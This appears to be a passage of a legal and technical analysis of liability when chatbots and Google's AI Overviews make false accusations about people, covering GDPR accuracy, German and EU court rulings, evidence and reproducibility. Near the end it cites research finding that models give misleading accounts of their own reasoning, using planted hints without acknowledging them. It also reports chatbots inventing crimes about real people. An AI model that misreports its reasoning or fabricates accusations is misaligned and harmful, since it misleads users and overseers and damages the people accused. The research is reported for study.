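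On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) upholds the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, which concerned the Garante's competence, and does not examine the other nine. The court therefore did not overturn the substance of the decision, although Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling and before the court had published its reasons, said that it had. The judge held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland once OpenAI had an establishment there, whether the breaches were finished or continuing, because the Garante had not yet taken a final decision. Otherwise, the judge reasoned, a court would have to examine the breaches before it could tell which regulator was competent to examine them.

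*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there, so it may now be impossible for anyone to pursue some breaches. The objection is weaker for accuracy because ChatGPT still generates text about people, and Ireland can examine what it does now. But because of the judgment, the only case that led to a fine has produced no court ruling on how the accuracy principle applies to a chatbot.

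Regulators have changed AI companies' behaviour without fines. Cross-Border Data Forum points out that OpenAI introduced a privacy notice and an opt-out from training within weeks of the Italian ban. In 2024 the Irish regulator got Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts, and went to court to stop X from using such posts to train Grok. Both Irish interventions concerned training data, so they are weak evidence of how the regulator will treat false accusations in a model's output.

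### Whether a model holds personal data

A provider could also argue that the GDPR does not apply to the model. The law covers information relating to an identifiable person. If a model contains no such information, people have no right to have the model itself corrected.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. Binns and Edwards set out the paper's three arguments. First, a model does not store a sentence such as "Mia Müller has lied", only fragments such as "Mü" and "ller". Second, training turns text into abstract mathematical representations, which lose the connection to a particular person. Third, the frequent pairing of "Mü" and "ller" is a pattern in the language, not information about any person named Müller.

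Binns and Edwards find these claims misleading and sometimes wrong. GPT-4 treats "Müller" as one token, but its representation of that token depends on the surrounding words, so it can distinguish the footballers Thomas and Gerd Müller. Encrypted personal data also looks abstract, yet it is still personal data for whoever holds the key. The words "2008 US Presidential Election winner" often come before "Obama", and this pattern in the language is also a fact about a person. Binns and Edwards also cite experiments in which researchers located individual facts inside a model and changed them.

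They accept Hamburg's position in one situation. If a model has learned nothing about a particular Mia Müller, and writes that she lied only because similar names appeared near similar words in its training data, the sentence may not refer to anybody. Models have probably learned nothing about many ordinary people, perhaps including Verrill. But when a user asks what happened to the rowing club's accountant and names him, the answer is plainly about him, whatever the model had learned beforehand.

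Hamburg accepted this too. Its paper allows people to claim access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The dispute is therefore mostly about remedies. In Hamburg's view, the provider can satisfy Verrill by keeping the accusation out of the chatbot's answers. Binns and Edwards think his claim may extend to the model itself, which the provider may have to change if that is technically possible.

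In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The opinion says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, must be insignificant. The developer must document this, and if the documents do not convince the regulator that it took effective measures, the regulator may find that the developer failed its duty under Article 5(2) of the GDPR. Even if a model is anonymous, the GDPR applies to personal data that a company processes when it uses the model.

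The opinion therefore decides the question largely through the burden of proof. A company relying on Hamburg's theory has to show that it is true of its own model. A provider whose chatbot can recite accurate biographies of private individuals would have trouble doing so.

Pending amendments could alter this argument, but not the accuracy principle. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would change parts of the GDPR. Information would no longer be personal data for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person it relates to, and developers might use that definition to argue that their models fall outside the law. That definition would not help them with an answer that names Verrill. The proposal would also confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, provided people have an unconditional right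 to object.

That last condition could help Verrill more than anything in the current Article 21, because he would not have to give reasons and the provider could not respond with grounds of its own. The proposal does not change the accuracy principle, the duty to demonstrate compliance, or the rights to rectification, erasure and restriction. It may still change before it becomes law. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) reports that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor support the aim of simplifying the rules but resist the new definition of personal data.

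### A duty built for records

Critics of the accuracy principle say that it works better for stored records than for chatbots. A bank employee can find a customer's wrong date of birth, check it against a passport and correct it once. A chatbot has no such entry to correct because it writes a new answer each time. Binns and Edwards point out that small changes in the question can produce quite different answers, so no provider can check them all. Requiring a guarantee of accuracy would therefore shut such products down, which also worried Judge Cason in Georgia.

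Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that regulators expect too much from accuracy. Checking a statement against known facts works for a date of birth, but it misses answers that leave out important context or present one view as the consensus. They also describe an "accuracy paradox", in which improvements make people trust a system more and check it less. The paradox applies to accusations too, since the more often a chatbot is right about people, the more readily an employer will believe it when it wrongly calls an applicant a thief. Li and colleagues still want developers to improve accuracy, but they want other safeguards as well, such as answers that express uncertainty.

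OpenAI's defence in Italy suggests a further objection, based on purpose. The Court of Justice held in Nowak (2017) that accuracy depends on the purpose of collecting the data. A candidate's wrong exam answers are accurate data because they correctly record what the candidate knew. A provider might argue that a chatbot's answers are likewise only samples of plausible text, and that it never offered them as facts.

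The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce considered this argument in a May 2024 report. As the Garante summarises it, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it thought users would probably take the answers as accurate whether they were or not. OpenAI therefore has to explain how ChatGPT generates text and how unreliable the result can be, but doing so does not release it from the accuracy principle. The taskforce also said that a company cannot excuse a breach of the GDPR by claiming that compliance is technically impossible.

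The taskforce called these views preliminary and did not say what OpenAI must do beyond warning users. Binns and Edwards consider its suggestions timid, because disclaimers are already everywhere. Still, the taskforce's treatment of purpose is convincing. Exam answers are useful because they show the candidate's mistakes, whereas people who ask a chatbot about a job applicant want to learn about the applicant, not which sentences are statistically likely.

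The main reply to the critics is that the accuracy principle does not demand a guarantee. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius read it as a duty to take reasonable steps, which depend on the purpose of the processing and on a balance between the harm inaccurate data could do to the person and the burden that greater accuracy would place on the controller. The text is less clear than this. Its first half requires data to be accurate without qualification, and only the second half, on erasing and correcting errors, mentions reasonable steps. But courts are unlikely to read the first half as absolute, because every misprint in a database would then be a breach.

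On this reading, the duty can fit generated text reasonably well because it can require more care where an error would do more harm. A provider need not verify every hobby its chatbot attributes to someone, but an accusation of murder or theft justifies much more effort. Some checks do not require anyone to read every answer. Li and colleagues report that Sweden's regulator recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review, while Britain's has applied the accuracy principle to models' output as well as their training data.

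Providers also could not avoid the duty by presenting an accusation as the model's opinion. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the accuracy principle covers opinions, which makes it wider than the rule in TU and RE about statements of fact. They define an opinion as an assertion based on facts about the person, and a fabricated claim has no such basis.

"Reasonable steps" is a vague standard, and a well-resourced company can always list the steps it has taken. The GDPR gives that evidence some weight before anyone complains. After a complaint, the duty concerns specific data about that person, much like the German duty of care, so general improvements would not resolve Holmen's complaint. If Verrill denies taking the £14,000, a regulator could reasonably expect the provider to look for the source of the claim.

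## Whether a generated claim should be treated like a search result

A provider that does not want to look for the source of an accusation can argue that its answer is only a new kind of search result. If that is right, the rule from TU and RE applies, and the accused person must bring evidence that makes the falsity obvious. Tomas Verrill, who has one letter and one friendly witness, would then lose against a chatbot provider, just as he would against a search engine. Google made a similar argument in Munich in 2026 and lost, but four days later a court in Berlin accepted a related argument in a trademark case.

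### Why courts go easy on search engines

In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice explained why a search engine needs to act only after someone reports an obvious violation to it. As Munich's regional court, LG München I, summarises the reasoning in its judgment of 28 May 2026, nobody can make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and a general duty to check pages would endanger those engines. The operator also usually cannot find out whether a page is right, as the Cologne appeal court said in TU and RE's case.

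Treating a generated claim like a search result assumes that somebody else wrote the content and that the injured person can pursue that author. Delisting a search result leaves the page online, which limits the damage from a wrong decision. Someone whose request fails can still go to the publisher, and readers can still find a delisted page with other search terms.

| Reason for a light duty | Link in a search result | Fabricated claim | Conflated claim | Repeated claim |
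|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else wrote it | Yes | No | Others wrote the facts, but the system joined them | Yes, though the system may reword it |
| The person can sue the author | Usually | There is no other author | The sources said nothing false about the person | Usually, if the provider can name the source |
| The operator cannot check it | Yes | It can find that no source exists | It can see that the sources concern somebody else | It can check the wording, but not whether the source is right |
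| People need the service to use the web | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| The source stays online after removal | Yes | There is no source | Yes, and it is still true of the other person | Yes |

The case of the illustrator whom Google's summary presented as a murderer shows why conflated claims should be treated like fabricated ones for this purpose. The newspaper had credited the illustrator correctly, so the illustrator had no grounds to sue it and no error to ask it to correct. A rule that relies on the publisher to answer for the content would not have helped.

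A provider can nearly always compare a generated sentence with the pages it came from, but it can rarely find out whether those pages are right. For a fabricated or conflated claim, the comparison is enough, because it shows that the claim about this person appears on none of the pages. For a repeated claim, it confirms only that the claim appears there, and the provider knows as little about the truth as a search engine operator does. If the model answered from its training alone, there is no list of pages to compare, so the provider's staff would have to search for a source themselves, which is more work but manageable for a single complaint.

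### The two Munich publishers

The claimants in Munich were a publishing house with twelve imprints and its subsidiary, which mainly publishes books and magazines on technology and history. They presented two searches, from 20 and 26 January 2026, that combined the name of the parent's online shop with "Betrugsmasche", the German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggested that word. Both searches returned an AI Overview with the answer "Yes", a list of the scam's typical features and advice on what to do about it. The overviews connected the publishers with unrelated companies, and both cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

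The publishers' lawyers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

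Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, and so had to act only on obvious violations. It said the complaints revealed none. Google did not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies, and the publishers had not explained why the remaining statements were false. It had given TU and RE much the same answer years earlier.

The court rejected the comparison with search results in paragraphs 33 to 47. The overviews summarised and evaluated the results in new words and under new headings, and opened by confirming what the user had asked. Most importantly, they contained statements that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as the connection with the other companies. The court attributed the statements to Google because Google had introduced the system and only it could influence the algorithms.

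The court also considered the Federal Court's reasons for sparing search engines. It found that Google could check an overview without contacting any website, by comparing it with the pages underneath, and had not done so even after the complaint. It reasoned that many people may find overviews convenient but nobody needs them, because links alone make the mass of data on the internet usable. Google relied on a 2013 Federal Court ruling about autocomplete, which generally required Google to act on a suggested search term only after notice. The Munich judges thought an overview went well beyond a suggested search term because it gives an answer rather than a question.

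Paragraph 46 matters most to someone in Verrill's position. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a person with a good complaint that needed proper investigation could not sue the websites, which never made the statement, and could not make Google act. The judges called this a gap in protection. They saw no reason to limit Google's duty to obvious cases once it receives a complaint. They left open whether Google has to check an overview before anybody complains, since the publishers had complained twice.

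### How the court decided what was untrue

These were interim proceedings, so each side only had to make its facts credible, as in the Hamburg case against xAI. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the statement came from the association of German publishers and booksellers. Google responded with complaints from customer reviews and forum posts about unjustified payment reminders, missing deliveries and poor service.

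| What the publishers wanted stopped | Why the judges decided as they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They are connected with the other companies | The sworn statement denied it, and Google offered nothing specific in reply | Banned |
| They use scams or dubious practices | An opinion, but one that rested mainly on the false connection | Banned |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | An opinion without facts behind it, since the reviews complained of other things | Banned |
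| The parent company bills for services after phone calls that never took place | It came from the law firm's article about somebody else | Banned |
| They demand payment twice, change names, withhold paid content and cannot be reached | Damaging facts that Google had to make credible, and anonymous reviews did not do so | Banned |
| They work with a debt collection company | Not damaging enough for the burden to fall on Google, and the publishers had not shown it was false | Allowed |
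| They sell subscriptions and collect debts dishonestly | Neither overview said this, though readers might infer it | Allowed |

The burden of proof decided the disputes about demands for payment and about the debt collector. On the payment claims and the three grouped with them, the court applied the principle of section 186 of the Criminal Code, under which the speaker loses if the truth remains in doubt. It treated the claim about the publishers not answering the telephone as untrue for the purposes of the case because Google had not made it credible, without finding that they always answered. The debt collector claim was neutral, so the burden fell on the publishers, who lost because they offered no evidence, although that claim may well have been a mistake too.

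The reasons in paragraphs 33 to 47 fit claims that no source contains, but the ruling on the payment claims goes further. Complaints about reminders and missing deliveries did appear in the reviews, so comparing the overview with its sources might have turned up some support, and the publishers could in principle have pursued the reviewers. The judges replied that Google had made the claims its own by phrasing them in a way no reviewer had, and that it had not shown that anyone or anything had checked them. That is reasonable for these overviews, because a customer who writes "they billed me twice" reports one event, whereas the overview presented double billing as a feature of a scam. The judges' answer would be less convincing if the overview had stated that several reviewers complain of double billing and linked to the reviews.

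The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than a human critic's. An algorithm generated the opinion that the publishers were dubious, and it did not express any person's conviction, so the judges regarded it mainly as part of Google's business. This reasoning makes it harder for a provider to defend a damaging answer as opinion.

### What the Munich judgment leaves open

The ruling is provisional. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, an analysis by a German law firm, explains that full proceedings must follow unless Google accepts the injunction as final. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction. The court considered the injunction still necessary even though the overviews had changed, because Google had not given a binding promise to stop and the old statements might return.

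Because the claimants were companies, the court did not apply the GDPR, which protects only natural persons. It noted that the GDPR, where it applies, in principle takes precedence over national law. If Verrill sued over an AI Overview, Google could therefore argue that Article 17 governs his case and that the manifest standard from TU and RE applies. The court's reasons would help him reply, because none of them depends on the claimants being companies. But no judge has yet used them to reject the manifest standard in a case about an individual.

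Google said in June that it would appeal, and it had one month to do so at the higher regional court. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, quotes its statement that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" and not the way AI Overviews display web content in general. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* notes that Google did not explain how to distinguish the two. No decision on an appeal had appeared by early December 2026.

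In the Berlin case, LG Berlin II (2026), a company in a cosmetics group sought a trademark injunction against Google because its AI answers listed cheap perfume imitations, known as "scent twins", alongside the company's brand names and linked to the sellers. The judges refused, because a company infringes a trademark only if it controls the use of the sign and uses it in its own commercial communication. They held that Google does not steer the content of the answers and only creates the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* describes the ruling as contradicting the one in Munich.

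The two courts describe the same product in opposite ways, and both descriptions are accurate because Google decides how the system works but does not choose the individual sentences. Under trademark law, the question is whether Google is using a brand to sell something, which it hardly is when it lists perfumes it does not stock. Under German personality law, the question is who made a statement. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's comparison, adds that the facts also differed. The Berlin answers largely stayed within what the ordinary search results showed, and the court found that a link backed each statement, while the Munich overviews went beyond their sources. On this reading, the rulings are compatible because they apply to different kinds of output. The Berlin claimant also made clear that it was not complaining about Google's failure to act after a notice, so the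 court did not have to consider what difference a notice would make.

Other German courts lean towards the Munich court's view. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists a Frankfurt decision of September 2025 that accepted liability for AI Overviews in principle under competition law, the Hamburg order about Grok, and a May 2026 judgment in Hamm under the law of unfair competition. The Frankfurt claimant, a surgeon, still lost because, according to PPC Land, the overview was not false. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may therefore first consider responsibility for generated text in a case that does not concern reputation.

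### The case for treating summaries as search

The Berlin court held that a reasonably attentive user sees an AI answer as a way of finding information. The links show that the content comes from elsewhere, and anyone who doubts a sentence can click on them. Google told the Munich judges that users know they must not trust AI information blindly. On this view, an AI answer is a longer version of the preview text under an ordinary search result, and in England Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not the publisher of such previews.

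Summaries are also most useful when they are negative. TCI Law gives the example of someone who asks Google whether a suspicious email is a phishing attempt. In its view, stopping the system from criticising anybody would be a largely safe way to prevent unlawful statements, but such a system would be useless to people with a problem to solve. The search in Munich is a good example, since people who add "scam" to a company's name usually want to know whether to pay a bill, and some of them will lose money if they find no warning.

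The Munich court's argument that nobody needs AI Overviews is also weaker than it looks. Nobody strictly needed preview texts or better ranking either, and people once managed without search engines. If courts protect only the features that the internet cannot do without, companies will take a legal risk whenever they improve search. The Federal Court had called search engines necessary, but it had also written that society wants them and that the law approves of them as a business. Something similar may become true of AI answers as people grow used to them.

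The argument about links works when the links support the text. In Munich, the source shown with both overviews never mentioned the publishers, and a reader who saw a law firm's name beside the warning would probably have trusted the warning more. Oumi's tests suggest that links often don't support the text above them. The Munich judges also relied on German press law, which protects people from false headlines even when the article inside would correct them. The Berlin court had in mind an attentive user who clicks on links, but the Munich judges said overviews would lose much of their benefit if users had to check every link.

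Google told the Munich judges that liability would make AI in search impossible, but according to the judgment it neither explained nor substantiated this. Google's own conduct suggests otherwise, because after the complaint its system produced a text that distinguished the publisher from the dubious company. That text was more helpful to a worried customer than the original warning or no text at all. TCI Law fears that providers must now prevent errors before anyone reports them, but paragraph 45 of the judgment leaves room for a duty that begins with a complaint. Google would then have to check an overview against its sources only if someone objected to it.

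If Google had to prove the truth of every critical report that its overviews repeat accurately, it would be in the position the Federal Court wanted to protect search engines from. This concern does not apply to claims that appear in no source, because readers do not benefit from a warning about the wrong company.

### The EU's exemption for hosts

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content they supplied unless it knows about the content and fails to remove it quickly. The rule replaces a similar one in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Language model providers would like to use it for the same reason that American companies would like to use Section 230.

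The Article 6 exemption for hosts does not fit generated text, because no user supplied the text. The Munich judges held that Google was not acting merely as a host and could not rely on Article 6. They also noted that the exemption does not stop a court from ordering a host to end a violation. So even if a chatbot's provider counted as a host, Verrill could ask a court to stop the accusation, and the exemption would mainly protect the provider from paying damages. The exemption is more useful to others, such as a public forum where a user posts the chatbot's answer about Verrill, because the forum is an ordinary host of that post.

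About six months before the Munich judgment, the Court of Justice had limited the protection the exemption gives when personal data are involved. The CJEU's press release on the Russmedia case, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), describes an advertisement that an unidentified person placed on a Romanian online marketplace in August 2018. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which owned the site, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A first court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award on the ground that Russmedia was only a host.

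On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a controller of the woman's data, jointly with the advertiser, although it had not written the advertisement and did not know that it was false. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, decided how to present them and let people place them anonymously. As a controller, it had to be able to demonstrate that the data were accurate. Because it could expect advertisements with sensitive data, it also had to build in a way to identify them before publication, check whether the advertiser was the person shown and, if not, refuse the advertisement unless that person had explicitly consented or another exception applied. It could not rely on the exemption for hosts to avoid these duties.

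Russmedia weakens the argument that a company has little responsibility for what it did not write. If a marketplace must check a stranger's advertisement before publishing it, a provider whose own system composes the accusation can hardly ask for less responsibility. The Court required a check the company was able to make, on who had placed the advertisement, rather than an investigation into what the woman did for a living. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to look for a source that supports the accusation and concerns the right person, which a provider can do without deciding whether Verrill took the money.

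The judgment does not settle the question. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, stresses that the Court relied on the sensitive nature of the data, for which the GDPR generally demands explicit consent. Information about someone's sex life is sensitive even if false, so a fabricated story about a person's affairs would probably qualify, but an accusation of theft would not. Article 10 of the GDPR separately restricts data about criminal offences, and it is unknown whether the Court would require a similar check before publication for such data. Woods also notes that the Court's ruling on the exemption relied on a clause in the old directive that the Digital Services Act did not carry over. However, the Act includes a provision leaving the GDPR unaffected, which may lead to the same result.

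In Russmedia, the Court cited TU and RE to show that a search engine can be a controller, but it did not change the manifest standard for search engines. EU law therefore already imposes different duties on different controllers. A search engine must check a link when somebody complains, while a marketplace must look for sensitive data before it publishes. Calling a chatbot a controller does not settle which of these it resembles, so we have to look at why the search engine's duty is light.

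### Which outputs the delisting rule fits

The delisting rule fits an answer that accurately reports what a page says and links to it. Suppose a local newspaper reported that the rowing club suspected Verrill, and a chatbot wrote that the newspaper had reported this. The journalist knows why the paper printed the story, and Verrill can sue the paper. The provider is no better able to judge the report than a search engine is. Asking Verrill for evidence of obvious falsity, or for a ruling against the newspaper, is as fair or unfair as it would be for a search result. English law would take a different approach because of its repetition rule.

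Even then, the generated sentence has to be faithful to the article. It resembles the thumbnails in TU and RE's case more than the links, because the system takes something out of an article and shows it on its own. Google could not rely on the article to justify the thumbnails. If the newspaper wrote that the club suspected Verrill and the chatbot writes that he defrauded it, the newspaper did not make that accusation. The same is true if the chatbot leaves out the paper's later report that the club had withdrawn its suspicion. The provider can find both errors by reading the articles.

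The rule for search results does not fit fabricated and conflated claims. No one but the provider made the accusation or can answer for it, and the provider can discover the problem without investigating the underlying events. The rule would hold the person accused to a standard designed to protect other people's reporting, when there is no reporting to protect. The usefulness of AI answers to many people does not change this, because the answers without a source are not the useful ones.

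Some answers are hard to classify because the model may be repeating a claim from its training data whose source the provider cannot name. Verrill then has no newspaper to sue and no article to rebut, and neither he nor a judge can tell whether the model made the claim up. The reasons for giving search engines a light duty all depend on an identifiable page that somebody else wrote, so a provider that wants the same rule should first have to produce that page.

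## What evidence each side can produce

A complaint about a chatbot can involve three separate facts: that the chatbot made the claim, that the claim is false, and that the chatbot will make it again. Good evidence for one can be useless for proving the others. For example, a screenshot of a chatbot calling Tomas Verrill a thief is evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but it does not help anyone decide whether he is a thief.

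| Fact in dispute | What the accused person may have | What the provider may have |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot made the claim | Screenshots, a link to the chat, statements from people who saw the answer | The stored chat, the model version, the retrieved pages and the warnings on screen |
| The claim is false | Court and police records, an alibi, documents about the real culprit, a sworn denial | Retrieved pages and training text, which can reveal a mix-up or the lack of any source |
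| The chatbot will make it again | Later screenshots, answers that other people received after the complaint | Thousands of test runs, the model's probabilities, records of filters and updates |

The provider has much better evidence on the first and third facts. On the second, Verrill knows whether he took the money but may have no way to prove it. The provider can only find out whether anyone else has made the accusation.

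### Proving what the chatbot wrote

A screenshot is easy to fake, and a genuine one can mislead if it leaves out the start of the conversation. Someone could ask for a short story in which Verrill robs a rowing club, then crop out the request. Google has made a milder argument against Robby Starbuck, claiming in its motion that he "himself elicited at least some" of the false answers and that this rules out a defamation claim (Mind Matters, 2025). The argument is good if he asked for fiction or coaxed the system into an accusation, but poor if he asked an ordinary question, because an employer might type the same words.

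Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint gives his exact question, quotes the answer, and includes a permanent link to the chat, which noyb says still exists. James Keene's amended complaint, as Bot Mutiny reports, lists named people who he says saw the same or similar results. Such witnesses can also testify about whether they believed what they read, which would matter in an English court.

The provider can keep a much fuller record. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use "lineage" for an auditable chain that runs from the source data through retrieval and the model's output to the effects of any action. When an output accuses someone, the useful parts are the user's question, the earlier messages, the provider's instructions to the model, the model version, the settings and the pages the system retrieved. Without such a record,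 Judge Adams could not determine the prominence or wording of Google's warning.

A provider may delete old chats, and the chat in which a recruiter asked about Verrill is private to the recruiter as well as evidence about Verrill. But a provider can search its own logs and report the result in confidence to a regulator or judge. It seems fair to ask Verrill for a dated screenshot or a witness, and for the question that was asked, if he knows it, and then to expect the provider to check its records. If the provider let the records be deleted after he complained, an adjudicator should be more willing to accept the screenshot.

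### Why the same question gives another answer

Asking the chatbot the same question again often fails to confirm a screenshot, even a genuine one. The software picks each token partly at random, so two answers can differ from the first word. Answers still vary when engineers remove that randomness by making the software always take the most probable token, a setting called temperature 0.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes a model's different answers to the same request mostly to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting the enormous number gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server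 is, changes the order of the additions. This slightly shifts the model's probabilities. When two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the lab sent one request 1,000 times to a large Qwen model and got 80 different answers, which matched for the first 102 tokens.

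*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these shifts were negligible for single tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An accusation that the model generates almost every time should therefore be easy to reproduce, while one that depends on a near-tie between tokens will appear in some runs and not others. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a small rounding difference in the early tokens can lead to a different chain of thought, so models that write out long reasoning before they answer are less stable.

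Other changes probably matter more than rounding. Earlier messages influence the answer, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) warns that small differences compound from one turn to the next. A system with retrieval may find different pages a week later. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that companies may release a new version under the same model name without announcing it.

A provider that has stored the whole conversation, the retrieved pages, the model version and the settings can overcome most of this. Engineers have written software that fixes the order of the additions, and *Stochastic CHAOS* describes systems that produce identical output on every run. Verrill can test only the public product, in whatever version is running that day.

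The Decoder's staff also could not reproduce the murder story about Holmen with ChatGPT, Mistral, Gemini, DeepSeek or Claude. noyb had released only one screenshot of the chat, although it said that Holmen had already asked about his brother and other matters in it. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off and that the answer could be reconstructed from other accounts, but it had not shared evidence of this.

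The failed attempt is weak evidence that the answer never appeared. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, noyb itself had said that ChatGPT stopped producing the story after an update, which it linked to web search. The Decoder was therefore probably testing a different system from the one Holmen used. The other four chatbots run on different models, and models seldom share each other's mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined questions on which one Qwen model gave the same wrong answer every time. A Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

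The missing part of the chat is a more serious gap. If Holmen had mentioned Trondheim or his sons earlier, that would explain why ChatGPT included true details, though not why it added a murder. OpenAI could probably settle this by checking the full chat.

### How many clean answers show that a claim has gone

Suppose a chatbot includes an accusation in a fraction r of its answers to a question. If each try is independent, the probability that the accusation appears at least once in n tries is:

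P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a model makes a damaging claim in 1% of its answers to a prompt, someone who tries the prompt ten times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the claim. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 tries in which the claim never appears, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05.

| Rate of the accusation | Chance that ten tries reveal it | Clean tries needed for 95% confidence that the rate is lower |
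|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 29,956 |

The arithmetic helps the accused person in one way, because a single genuine repeat proves that the provider has not fixed the problem, while no number of clean answers proves that it has. A provider that tells Verrill it has fixed the accusation should be able to show at least 299 clean answers, which a computer can generate easily. Even then, the rate could still be just under 1%, which would leave about an 18% chance that at least one of the next 20 people to ask about him would see the accusation. For a politician about whom thousands of people ask, the provider would need a far larger test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave safely in a small trial and still fail when it handles billions of requests.

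The formula also applies only to the question the tester asked. "Who is Tomas Verrill?" might never produce the fraud accusation, while "Why did Verrill leave the rowing club?" produces it one time in ten. Asking 299 different questions once each does not solve this, because if one of them produces the accusation half the time, the test will miss it half the time.

The accusation can also change. Keene alleges that after earlier Overviews described a life sentence and gun dealing, one on 28 September 2026 described a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. He says he was never charged with a weapons offence. A test that looked only for the life sentence would have missed this accusation.

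A provider can address some of this because it has access to the model. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each question would elicit the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest probability in a set of questions rises predictably as the set grows, which let them forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. A provider could apply the same method to a few hundred varied questions about Verrill.

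The provider could also search for the conversations most likely to end in an accusation, but the tools for this are immature. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for efficiently generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour turns up and then trains a copy on those examples. That baseline is slowest when the accusation is rare, which is when the provider most needs help.

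These results apply only to the model version that the provider tested, and an update can undo them. To claim a fix credibly, the provider would need to report the model version, the date, the questions and the number of tries, and repeat the test after each major update.

### What a chatbot reports about itself

People who find a false answer often ask the chatbot to explain it, and some treat the reply as an admission, as Starbuck does in his lawsuit. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes Gemini's reply that it had "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" when asked about him. Starbuck also relies on a chatbot's figure for how many users had received falsehoods about him, but Adams accepted that figure only for the motion to dismiss.

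Research on models' self-reports gives little reason to trust such statements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a question. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. When something in the question biased their answers, they generally gave other reasons. A chatbot's explanation of why it accused Verrill may therefore be plausible without being the actual reason.

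Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show models observing their own internal states. In the first, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well, so the models may not have been observing their internal states. In the second, researchers altered a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the internal activity alone and worded the prompt to push the model towards an idea. Four open models often reported tampering in those trials too, even when instructed to distinguish tampering from the effect of the prompt. This casts doubt on a chatbot's "admission" that its makers rigged it against a user, since asking whether they did pushes it towards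 that idea in much the same way.

Other results are more favourable. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, although it also calls their self-reports unreliable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can sometimes, but not consistently, report accurately on their internal states. None of this would help with Starbuck's evidence, because even perfectly accurate reports on a model's internal states would not show how many other people had received an answer or what Google's executives intended. Those facts are in usage logs and company emails, which his lawyers can ask for in discovery. The chatbot's statements are useful mainly as a hint about what to request.

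A chatbot's statements about its own accusation are weak evidence for either side. An apology to Verrill and a retraction in its output are not evidence that he is innocent, because it might have produced the same text if he were guilty. If the output attributes the fraud allegation to a newspaper article, that is not evidence that the article exists.

### Checks that do not rely on the chatbot's word

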